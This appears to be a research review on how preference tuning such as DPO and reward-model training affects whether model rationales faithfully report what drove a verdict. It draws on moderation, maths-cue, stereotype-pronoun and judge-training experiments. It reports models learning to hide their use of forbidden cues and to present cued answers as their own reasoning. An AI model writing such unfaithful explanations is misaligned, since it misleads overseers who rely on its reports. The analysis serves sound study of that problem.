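For one pair of outputs, y₊ (chosen) and y₋ (rejected), the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and

Δ = log [P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)] − log [P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)].

P is the model in training and P₀ is the starting model. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ. Suppose both outputs contain the verdict "hateful" and differ only in their rationales, r₊ and r₋.

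If the model writes the verdict first, log P(y | x) equals log P(v | x) + log P(r | x, v) for each output. The term log P(v | x) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens for P₀, which leaves

Δ = log [P(r₊ | x, v) / P₀(r₊ | x, v)] − log [P(r₋ | x, v) / P₀(r₋ | x, v)].

The loss no longer contains the verdict's probability. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result token by token for models that extract structured records from text. Every token before the first difference between the two outputs contributes equal and opposite terms to the gradient, so DPO gives it no direct signal.

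If the model writes the rationale first, the verdict follows a different text in each output, and its two terms no longer match. Δ then includes an extra part:

log [P(v | x, r₊) / P₀(v | x, r₊)] − log [P(v | x, r₋) / P₀(v | x, r₋)]

Training can raise this part by making "hateful" more likely after the chosen rationale and less likely after the rejected one, even though both outputs had the same verdict and nobody objected to it. Suppose the starting model writes "hateful" with probability 0.9 after either rationale. If training changes this to 0.95 after the chosen rationale and 0.8 after the rejected one, Δ rises by log(0.95/0.8), or about 0.17, even if the model writes each rationale as often as before. This effect is weak when the verdict is already almost certain, because the gradient of log P with respect to the model's raw score for the verdict shrinks as P approaches 1. Sun and colleagues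 included same-verdict pairs when training rationale-first judges, and the judges' accuracy changed as well.

A developer could apply the loss to the rationale tokens only, which removes the extra part. In a rationale-first model the verdicts can still change, because

P(v | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(v | x, r),

and training has changed how often the model writes each rationale. She also needs to check that the pairs really share a verdict. If she simply pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as Ferreira and colleagues did, some pairs may contain different verdicts, and a preference for better prose then trains the verdict directly.

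Even when the verdict cancels from the loss, shared weights can move it. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of one small training step on any token. Applied to the verdict, it gives

change in log P(v | x) ≈ c × (∇log P(v | x) · ∇Δ),

where c is a positive number and each ∇ lists how a quantity responds to every weight in the model. The verdict stays put only if the two lists are at right angles, and nothing in the loss makes them so. For a frozen classifier with a separate explainer, the product is exactly zero.

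Training can also change the rationales in ways that no rater asked for. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that losses of this type control only the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected outputs. On a summarisation dataset, the gap widened in some runs while both outputs became more likely, and in others while both became less likely. When both become less likely, the lost probability goes to other outputs, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that which outputs gain depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the outputs are. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, and that such effects spread between training examples.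 Training on a preference for a polished sentence about demeaning language in one post's rationale could therefore make similar sentences more common in the rationales for other posts.

### Two rationales for one verdict

Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for where preference tuning ends up if it fully optimises the reward minus the penalty. The tuned model gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take β = 0.2 and two possible rationales for calling the Eastside post hateful:

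| Rationale | Starting probability | Quality score | e^(score/0.2) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The taunt and the word 'finna' together make this post hateful." | 0.7 | 0.4 | 7.39 | 5.17 | 0.24 |
| "The taunt alone makes this post hateful." | 0.3 | 0.8 | 54.60 | 16.38 | 0.76 |

The second rationale is false, because without "finna" the post's score drops below the flagging threshold. A rater who sees only the post cannot know this, and the second rationale sounds more like a legitimate reason to remove the post. Tuning cuts the share of true rationales from 70% to 24%. The calculation covers only rationales given with the verdict "hateful", so the verdict's probability stays the same, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the change.

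The true rationale's probability after training depends heavily on β. It is 0.61 with β = 1 and 0.04 with β = 0.1, which is a weaker penalty. Ideal training would end at these values, but real runs may not reach them.

Reinforcement learning on the same scores would also shift the verdict, because the rescaling then covers both labels. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to call the post hateful or not, and every rationale for "not hateful" scores 0.5. Those rationales get a multiplier of 12.18, while the two rationales for "hateful" in the table get an average of 21.55, weighted by their starting probabilities. The probability of "hateful" rises from 50% to 64% only because raters prefer the rationales for that label.

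### Where the argument fails

If the more persuasive rationale is also the true one, the same mechanism improves faithfulness. Swapping the two scores in the table raises the true rationale from 0.7 to about 0.95. For a good classifier, the more persuasive rationale may usually be the true one, because the verdicts mostly depend on the features that people would cite.

An average can then hide the harm. Suppose the persuasive rationale is true for 95% of posts and false for the 5% in which dialect affects the verdict, and the true rationale has a probability of 0.7 on every post before tuning. After tuning, its probability averages 0.91 across all posts but is only 0.24 on the posts where dialect affects the verdict. A quality reward can thus correlate with faithfulness overall and still reduce it on the posts with biased verdicts, where it matters most.

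The argument is also weaker when the verdict depends on the rationale, as in a pipeline. If a persuasive sentence replaces a true one in that case, the persuasive sentence helps cause the verdict.

We also can't tell from the argument how often decoupling happens. The two rewards allow both faithful and unfaithful rationales, and using the same features for both outputs may be easier for a model with shared weights to learn. The T5 models of Wiegreffe and colleagues, which passed both tests of association, may have learned to do this. Measuring how much faithfulness training removes requires experiments such as those of Ferreira and colleagues, who found that tuning tended to make explanations less faithful in two controlled tasks.

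### What different rewards receive

Quality rewards use different amounts of information, and the amount limits which faults each can penalise. One kind uses a *simulator*, a person or model that tries to predict the classifier's verdict with the help of the rationale.

| Quality reward | Information it uses | Faults it can penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency or repetition score | Rationale | Clumsy or repetitive text |
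| Comparison with reference reasons | Rationale and a human's reason | Departures from what the human wrote |
| Human rating or standard reward model | Input, verdict and rationale | False claims about the input, and reasons that don't support the verdict |
| Reader model that predicts the correct label | Input, rationale and correct label | Reasons that point to a wrong label |
| Simulator of the classifier | Input, rationale and the classifier's verdict | Reasons that point away from that verdict |
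| Counterfactual check | Input, edited input, rationale and both verdicts | Failure to mention a cue that changed the verdict |

Only the counterfactual check can penalise the moderation model for leaving "finna" out of its rationale, and only if someone thinks to edit that word. A simulator may even reward a rationale for revealing the label, and human ratings can also favour such rationales.

Reading a rationale more carefully doesn't show whether it is faithful. Sun and colleagues built a score that checks whether a judge's claims are supported, cover the important differences between the responses, and together justify the verdict. All three checks concern the rationale's text and the responses, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish faithfulness to the judge's internal decision process.

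Ferreira and colleagues supplied the missing information by removing a cue from the prompt and checking whether the answer changed. If it did, they added a sentence to the response saying that the answer depended on the cue, and then had the reward model score it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations of reward models. Its explainer proposes features of two responses that might account for the reward model's preference. The method tests each proposal by editing the text and uses the results to train the explainer.

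### Four rewards at once

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained a model on several rewards together. Their method, MaRio, used a T5 model with 0.7 billion parameters that wrote a rationale and then an answer to a multiple-choice question. It first learned to imitate rationales from GPT-3, filtered to those that led to correct answers. Training then repeated four steps:

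1. Sample new rationales and answers from the model.
2. Score each one on every reward.
3. Sort the scores for each reward into bins, and attach a marker for each bin to the text.
4. Train the model to produce each text when given its markers.

At test time, the researchers gave the model the markers for the highest bins. The four rewards were:

- **Plausibility:** the score that VERA, a model trained to judge commonsense statements, gives the rationale, from 0 to 1.
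- **Diversity:** the share of two-word sequences in the rationale that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-word sequences.
- **Consistency:** P(correct answer | question, rationale) − P(correct answer | question), which two separately trained reader models estimate.
- **Task correctness:** 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not.

Despite its name, the consistency reward compares the rationale with the correct answer, not with the model's own answer. One question in the data describes a bus travelling 40 mph faster than a bicycle and asks whether the bicycle will cover more or less distance in an hour. Before the reward training, the model wrote that the bicycle would cover more "because it is going faster than the bus". If the model then answered "more", that rationale would be label-consistent and might accurately describe the confusion behind the answer.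 It would still get a lower reward because it supports the wrong answer.

Ramnath and colleagues say that the properties they want in a rationale are "agnostic of the actual prediction made by the LM". That makes sense for a system meant to teach or inform, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation method must also work for wrong predictions. Wiegreffe and colleagues, whose measure MaRio adapted, note that such scores normally target the model's predicted label. They used correct labels instead because heavy noise often made their model's predictions unusable.

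MaRio succeeded on its own measures. The table compares the better of its two versions on each dataset with the model before reward training. The last column gives the share of questions for which most raters preferred only MaRio's rationale.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Plausibility | Consistency | Preferred MaRio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.64% → 65.07% | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.15% |
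| QuaRel | 76.99% → 79.89% | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65% → 66.06% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.49% |
| NumerSense | 46.23% → 55.28% | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.44% |
| QASC | 58.64% → 60.15% | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6% |

None of these measures tests what drove an answer, so MaRio's rationales could have become more or less faithful without changing the numbers in the table. The experiments do illustrate both halves of the factorisation argument. On OpenBookQA, a model trained only on samples with correct answers reached 65.86% accuracy, almost the same as MaRio, but raters preferred MaRio's rationales for 69.65% of questions and the other model's for 22.88%, so similar accuracy did not mean similar rationale quality.

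When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded a model only for the plausibility of its rationales, the accuracy of its answers also changed, rising from 76.99% to 80.62% on QuaRel but falling from 63.65% to 61.65% on OpenBookQA. The DPO derivation would suggest such changes for a model that writes its rationale first, although MaRio used a different training method. The extra training itself could account for some of the change, since the model also trained on its own sampled answers.

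Ramnath and colleagues also tried rewarding factual correctness, as estimated by a larger language model. The model being trained learned to repeat safe statements. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. When they added a reward for varied wording, it began to write incomplete rationales instead, such as a definition of hypothermia that never mentioned Venus, the subject of the question. A rater could spot either fault by reading the text, but reading alone would not show that a fluent rationale had left out the cue that led to the answer.

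## What preference tuning did to explanations in two controlled tasks

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether preference tuning makes explanations less faithful. They put a cue in each prompt and told the model not to use it. If the model uses the cue anyway, a truthful rationale has to reveal that the model broke the instruction, so a false rationale looks better.

Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, and they repeated the experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each model explains its reasoning step by step before picking an answer, so the cue can affect the verdict without appearing in the rationale.

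### The two tasks

In the *Math Book* task, the prompt lists a few problems, with solutions to some of them. It then poses one of the problems as a multiple-choice question and forbids the model to use the solutions. For the counterfactual edit, the researchers remove the solution to that problem and leave the others. One problem asks how long a man needs to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. The answer is 60 minutes, because he takes the first tablet straight away. Without the solution, the untuned model multiplied 15 by 5 and answered 75. With it, the model answered 60 and gave an explanation that reads like its own work, though it listed the times from 0 to 60 minutes much as the solution does.

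In the *BiasQA* task, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two pronouns. For example, a file clerk thanks a customer for letting "her" or "him" help with some reorganisation. The researchers instruct the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions, and their counterfactual edit replaces "file clerk" with "person". The untuned model chose "him" for the person and "her" for the clerk, calling "her" the most neutral option. Neither pronoun is correct, so the researchers recorded how often the model chose the stereotypical one.

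A preliminary check showed why a reward model might give higher scores to responses that don't mention the cue. A 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solution, and a right answer that didn't. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solution, right answers scored high with or without the admission. When it did, right answers with the admission scored lower than those without it. A moderation policy that forbids moderators to consider dialect could have the same effect, because a rationale that mentions "finna" would then describe a violation of the policy.

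### Counting unfaithful explanations

Ferreira and colleagues count an explanation as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model gives the cued answer, which is the correct option in Math Book and the stereotypical pronoun in BiasQA.
- The model gives a different answer when the cue is missing.
- The explanation does not admit to using the cue.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked the responses for admissions. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 95% of a sample of Math Book responses but on only 79% for BiasQA, where it tended to find admissions that weren't there. These errors can hide unfaithful explanations, so the BiasQA counts of unfaithful explanations may be too low.

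### Selecting the best of 16 responses

The researchers used two public reward models from the Skywork series, with 8 and 27 billion parameters. They first used these for best-of-N selection. With the larger reward model and the 8-billion Llama, the results were:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
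| Math Book: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, with "person" | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, accuracy rose by 18 points with the solution in the prompt and by 22 points without it, so the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from picking out correct answers, which the reward model could do with or without the solution. Admissions fell, but by little compared with the reported margins of error (±0.6 and ±0.8), so these results don't clearly show that hidden use of the solutions increased. For the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the advantage grew from 11.8 to 17.5 points.

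The BiasQA result is stronger. Naming a profession raised the share of stereotypical pronouns by 7.6 points in single responses and by 20.9 points in those the reward model selected. Admissions of relying on the stereotype also became more common, but by only 7 points. The reward model evidently scored stereotypical answers higher when the sentence named a profession, and many of the responses it selected did not mention the stereotype.

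Ferreira and colleagues also report that the share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily with N on both tasks. This measure is less reliable than it looks, because it compares the selected response to the prompt with the cue against a randomly drawn response to the prompt without it. If the solution were missing from both prompts, the selected response would be right 78.6% of the time and the random one 56.4%, so on at least 22% of problems the selected response would be right and the random one wrong. All of these would count as unfaithful, even though there was no solution to use. A fairer measure would apply the same selection to both prompts.

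### Training with DPO

The researchers then ran DPO on the best and worst of ten responses, with β = 0.1, and tested the tuned models in two ways. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step, while *majority voting* samples 16 responses and takes the most common answer. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations for the 8-billion model:

| | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, voting | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, voting |
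|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| DPO, smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO, larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Six of the eight figures rose after tuning. The two that fell were both for BiasQA with the smaller reward model, so the direction of the effect can depend on the choice of reward model. The 3-billion-parameter model behaved similarly under voting. Its Math Book figure rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model, while its BiasQA figure fell from 17.2% to 12.4% with the smaller one and rose to 19.5% with the larger.

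To see whether the verdicts or the rationales changed, it helps to separate the two. The next table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the share of cued answers and to the share of admissions, for the 8-billion model with greedy decoding:

| | Math Book answers | Math Book admissions | BiasQA answers | BiasQA admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 18.1 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
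| DPO, smaller reward model | 22.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| DPO, larger reward model | 23.9 | 4.3 | 17.6 | 16.7 |

With the larger reward model, the profession's effect on BiasQA answers grew by 12.8 points, but its effect on how often explanations acknowledged a stereotype grew by only 4.6 points. The share of explanations that did so barely changed, from 26.3% to 25.8%. Unfaithfulness therefore grew mainly because the verdicts depended more on the profession, while the rationales mentioned it about as often as before.

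The smaller reward model had a different effect. Admissions fell from 26.3% to 15.1% when the sentence named a profession, but they fell almost as far, from 14.3% to 3.9%, when "person" replaced the profession. An admission of stereotyping by profession can't be true when no profession is named, so many of the lost admissions were probably false positives. A developer who tracked only the admission rate would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the model was hiding its use of stereotypes much more often.

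In Math Book, preference tuning made the model use the solutions more. Admissions that it had used them also became more common, but they rose from almost zero and stayed below 5%.

### Answers that change for other reasons

A changed answer does not prove that the cue changed it. Taking out a solution or a profession alters the text, and a small alteration can tip a close decision even with greedy decoding. The published figures allow a rough check, because the cue's net effect on answers is

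net effect = (cued answer only with the cue) − (cued answer only without it).

An explanation could count as unfaithful only if the model was right with the solution and wrong without it. Before tuning, 23.6% of the 3-billion-parameter model's Math Book explanations counted as unfaithful under greedy decoding, but having the solution raised accuracy by only 7.9 points. The model must therefore have been right only without the solution on at least 15.7% of problems, which use of the solution can hardly explain. If unrelated changes are equally common in both directions, at most about a third of the 23.6% reflected use of the solution.

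The net effect is a better guide to what tuning did than the unfaithful count, because unrelated changes cancel out in it if they are equally common in both directions. For this model, DPO raised the net effect from 7.9 points to 24.4 with the smaller reward model and 26.2 with the larger. The unfaithful count rose much less, to 27.8% and 30.8%, because so much of the original count was noise, which hid part of the effect of tuning.

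The rise in BiasQA with the larger reward model also remains after the check, since the net effect on the 8-billion-parameter model went from 4.8 to 17.6 points. The evidence is mixed for the smaller reward model, where the net effect rose from 4.8 to 7.9 points under greedy decoding but fell from 10.5 to 8.0 under voting.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

The researchers also tried to repair the reward by adding an admission to responses that seemed to depend on the cue, before the reward model scored them. To pick out these responses, they compared the answers with and without the cue and tried two rules:

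- **Any change:** the two answers differ. This rule requires no knowledge of which answer the cue favours.
- **Change towards the cue:** the model gives the cued answer with the cue and a different answer without it.

After DPO with the repaired rewards, the shares of unfaithful explanations were:

| Reward model and rule | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, voting | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, voting |
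|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, any change | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Smaller, towards the cue | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Larger, any change | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Larger, towards the cue | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The repair worked well on BiasQA, where all eight figures are lower than with the ordinary reward and lower than before any tuning. It did little on Math Book. Under voting, every repaired model still gave more unfaithful explanations than the untuned one, and with the larger reward model, the any-change rule made the results slightly worse.

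Best-of-16 selection showed the same contrast. With the larger reward model, the towards-the-cue rule closed 71% of the gap between selection with and without the cue on BiasQA and 41% on Math Book. The any-change rule closed 32% and 9%. Adding the admission to every response had little effect, so the improvement depended on marking the right responses.

The number of options may partly explain the weaker result on Math Book. BiasQA offers two pronouns, so a changed answer must move either towards the stereotype or away from it. A maths problem has several wrong options, and a model that guesses will often switch between them, which triggers the any-change rule even though the solution didn't influence the answer. A correct answer may also still score high enough to win despite the added admission.

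The repair penalises responses for using the cue, whether or not they admit it, because the researchers added the admission even to explanations that already contained one. The BiasQA results fit this. With the larger reward model and greedy decoding, the profession's net effect on answers fell from 17.6 points to 9.8 under the any-change rule and 9.4 under the other, while admissions rose from 25.8% to 31.2% and 29.5% respectively. A similar repair might make fewer of the moderation model's verdicts depend on "finna", which would be good, but it would do little to directly reward the model for mentioning "finna" when a verdict still depended on it.

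Making the model stop using a forbidden cue can also reduce its accuracy. On the tablet problem, the model tuned with the ordinary reward answered 60 minutes, repeating a line from the solution after its own arithmetic failed. The two repaired models answered 120 and 90 minutes.

The researchers ran a preliminary test of whether the repair carries over to new material by giving the Math Book models 300 questions about software principles in the same format. The ordinary DPO models gained 15.2 to 24.9 points from having the solutions. The repaired models gained up to 2.8 points less in some comparisons and no less in others. The paper gives no figures for the untuned model on these questions, so the results do not show whether tuning had increased its use of solutions outside the original task.

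### Whether the rationale reward was responsible

The reward models scored the answer and explanation together, and the chosen and rejected responses could give different answers. The experiment therefore shows that preference tuning with a text-only reward can increase hidden use of a cue, but not that rewarding the rationale alone would do so. The experiment also lacked a control run with the same amount of training and a reward for the answers only.

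Such a control would matter most for Math Book, where the solution always leads to the correct answer, so any training that rewards correct answers also rewards using the solution. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this without rationales. It used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on 8,000 commonsense questions, with the correct letter as the chosen output and a random wrong letter as the rejected output. Every prompt contained a cue that reliably marked the correct answer. When the cue marked a wrong answer, the trained model gave that answer the highest score 61.9% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 14.0% when the cue was absent. At β = 0.05 the figure was 80.9%, and at β = 0.5 the cue made no difference. Part of the rise in Math Book could have the same cause.

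No answer in BiasQA is correct, but the best-of-16 results suggest that the larger reward model favoured stereotypical answers. Tuning on its scores would then push the verdicts towards stereotypes whatever the explanations said. Scoring only the rationale would remove this direct pressure on the verdict, though a rationale that argues for one answer still reveals which answer it supports.

### Evidence from other models

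The experiment seems to have no published replication. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* tested a related claim, that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead their human evaluators, and failed to replicate the original result in the one setting it studied. With a more realistic set-up, the misleading behaviour disappeared and training raised accuracy to over 70%. That study concerned a different experiment, but it is a reason for caution about conclusions from a few artificial tasks.

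Some independent support comes from OLMo 3, a model whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested these checkpoints on 100 multiple-choice questions that every checkpoint could usually answer. Each prompt included metadata naming a wrong answer. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the share of responses that followed the metadata fell from 19% to 15%, but the share of those responses that concealed its influence rose from 43% to 57%. The fine-tuned model often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict and said it was deferring to the metadata. After DPO, it was more likely to rework its reasoning until it reached the wrong answer and present the result as its own.

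Fewer responses followed the cue after DPO, so the proportion of all responses that followed it silently stayed at roughly 8% to 9%, although the responses that still followed it were harder to spot. "Concealed" is a loose description, because 57% of the concealing explanations after DPO mentioned the metadata without attributing the answer to it. Dhoot and colleagues present the result as a case study of one model family, and the comparison can't separate the effect of preferring certain explanations from that of preferring certain answers.

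*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and argues that language models' explanations do help. This is compatible with the OLMo 3 result, because an explanation can help predict a model's answers to ordinary questions and still leave out a planted cue.

The effect of tuning on faithfulness also depends on the task. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with pretrained models that imitated human explanations. The tuned models' explanations were more faithful on a set of commonsense questions, but less faithful on e-SNLI. The paper suggests that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, training for plausible explanations may also produce faithful ones. In Math Book and BiasQA, plausibility and faithfulness conflict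 by design, because the most convincing explanation leaves out the cue. These tasks show what can happen under such a conflict, but not how often it occurs in practice.

### Tuning the rationale while the verdict stays fixed

The cleanest experiment would freeze a classifier's verdicts, tune only its rationales on quality ratings, and count how often the rationales mention a cue before and after tuning. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Admoni and colleagues come closest in the tests where a tuned copy explained the original model's answers, but they rewarded agreement in token importance rather than quality.

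With the answers fixed, the agreement score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 18.2 to 20.2 on commonsense questions and from 12.0 to 15.0 on science questions. Letting the tuned model also choose the answers made little further difference, though it did make a difference for the smaller model. Training on rationales alone can therefore change how closely they track a fixed set of verdicts. But the gains did not always carry over to new questions. After training on the commonsense questions, the score on another dataset fell from 19.5 to 18.3.

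Admoni and colleagues also had three people rate the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 before tuning and 2.88 after. Agreement had improved, but a quality reward based on those ratings would have scored the two sets almost the same.

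## Judges and moderation models trained on verdicts and rationales

Ferreira and colleagues designed their tasks so that an honest explanation would look bad. In practice, developers more often have a classifier that gives the right verdict for a poor reason, and they want to improve the reason. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 reward both the verdict and the rationale. Some are generative judges, whose verdicts developers use as rewards when training other models, and others flag hateful memes. Each system needs a score for rationale quality, and a rise in that score is evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful rationales would tend to score lower.

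### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare a judge's reasons with those of human experts. The experts' reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts choose between two responses to a prompt and explain their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague or repeated ones. One prompt asked for adverts for something called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The experts preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and B didn't mention playing in advance, which the prompt had asked for.

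The judge lists its reasons before giving its verdict. Another model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1, and pairs reasons with points, using each at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the total score of the best pairing divided by the number of human points, averaged over all examples. On the adverts, OpenAI's o3 matched three of the four points, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini also preferred B, but it praised B's emoji and clear labels and matched none of the points. Both models are now old, but even the best of the 19 models compared averaged only about 40%.

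The training reward also depends on the order of the reasons. For each reason that matches a human point, Wang and colleagues calculate what share of the reasons so far, including that one, match. They add up these shares and divide by the number of human points. With four human points, matches in first, second and fourth place earn (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69, while matches in third, fourth and fifth place earn (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. They multiply the result by the verdict reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

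This raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%. It also improved the verdicts, with a 14-billion-parameter judge scoring 79.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% for one trained with the verdict reward alone. The improvement in rationales barely transferred to creative writing, where a different group of people had supplied the human points and consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

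Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons agree with human ones, which is a form of plausibility. A judge gets credit for a human point even if that point didn't affect its verdict, and gets none for reporting a real influence that no expert would name. It can also add reasons that played no part in its decision, because unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the training reward. Wang and colleagues describe models like o3-mini as right for the wrong reasons, but if the emoji did sway o3-mini, its rationale was faithful and its judgment was flawed.

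Wang and colleagues also tried training with the rationale reward alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. This is direct evidence that rewarding only the rationale can undermine even basic agreement between rationale and verdict. But they mention the result only in a brief note without figures, and most developers would keep a reward for correct verdicts.

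### Training the verdict can also worsen the reasons

Rewarding only the verdict lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, but was 0.05% with the combined reward.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar effect using a different measure, *spurious correctness*, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that come with an unsound rationale. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, and response B gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers A, but its rationale is that bullets are easy to scan.

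To decide which rationales are unsound, Lai and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference rationale for each comparison. For HelpSteer3 it combined the human reviews, and for two other datasets it worked from the correct label. Gemini then picked out the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the judge's rationale named them. The training reward is all or nothing, with one point if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes a check of this kind by a cheaper model, and zero otherwise. The results on HelpSteer3 were:

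| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| 8 billion, verdict reward only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| 8 billion, verdict and rationale | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| 14 billion, verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| 14 billion, verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Verdict-only training hardly affected the smaller judge here, but it increased spurious correctness in five of the six comparisons across the two judges and three datasets. Training only on verdicts can therefore damage rationales too.

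Worse rationales are not necessarily less faithful. Verdict-only training may teach a judge to skip careful checks and rely on superficial signals such as length or tone. If its rationales then mention length and tone, they are less convincing but may still accurately describe how it reached its verdicts. Alternatively, the judge may still use the substance of the responses while its rationales become generic praise, which would be decoupling. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. Editing the responses and checking whether the verdicts change would help to test it. For example, if removing the emoji from response B changed o3-mini's verdict, its praise of the emoji would have reported a real influence.

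Spurious correctness also depends on who writes the references. Gemini wrote the reference rationales knowing the right answer, much as the crowdworkers for e-SNLI justified labels they had been given. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of all the models tested, only 1.6% on one dataset where 62.7% of its verdicts were correct. Some of that advantage probably comes from comparing its reasons with references it wrote itself. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid justifications, but argue that strong models from different companies mostly agree on the decisive factors.

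### Judges of equal accuracy as teachers

Spurious correctness can matter even to a developer who never reads the rationales. Lai and colleagues used two judges with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The judges were Qwen3-14B (74.1% accuracy, 40.0% spurious correctness) and RRM-32B (74.7% accuracy, 59.0% spurious correctness). The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

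Across the judges in the study, the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale correlated at 0.947 with the trained models' performance, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. These figures come from only a handful of judges, several of which were versions of the same two models.

The result is some indirect evidence that poor rationales reflect poor decisions. If RRM-32B's superficial reasons were unrelated to its verdicts, we would have less cause to expect a model trained on those verdicts to go wrong. A judge that really prefers bulleted lists would teach another model to write them. But the two judges also differed in size and training, and a more capable judge could write better reasons and give better rewards without either depending on the other.

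### Choosing between two reasons for the same verdict

Sun and colleagues used a method called DeCert to train judges without reference rationales. DeCert comes closest to rewarding rationales separately from verdicts, because many of its training pairs contain two rationales for the same correct verdict.

In one such pair, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answered 6.62 hours. Response B divided by 3,600 where it should have multiplied and arrived at about five minutes. Qwen3-8B preferred A in both of its sampled judgments. One rationale identified B's conversion error. The other called the five-minute answer "factually correct" and preferred A partly because it used the standard rounded speed of light. DeCert scored them as follows:

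| | Rationale that found the error | Rationale that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall | 0.981 | 0.488 |

*Soundness* measures whether the claims in the rationale are true and follow from one another. A language model checks each claim against the responses and the earlier claims it depends on. A conclusion can score no higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on.

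To measure *coverage*, another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and both responses, but not the rationale or verdict, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. Coverage is the share of these issues, weighted by importance, that the rationale addresses with sound claims. Each claim can count towards only one issue, so a single broad remark can't cover them all.

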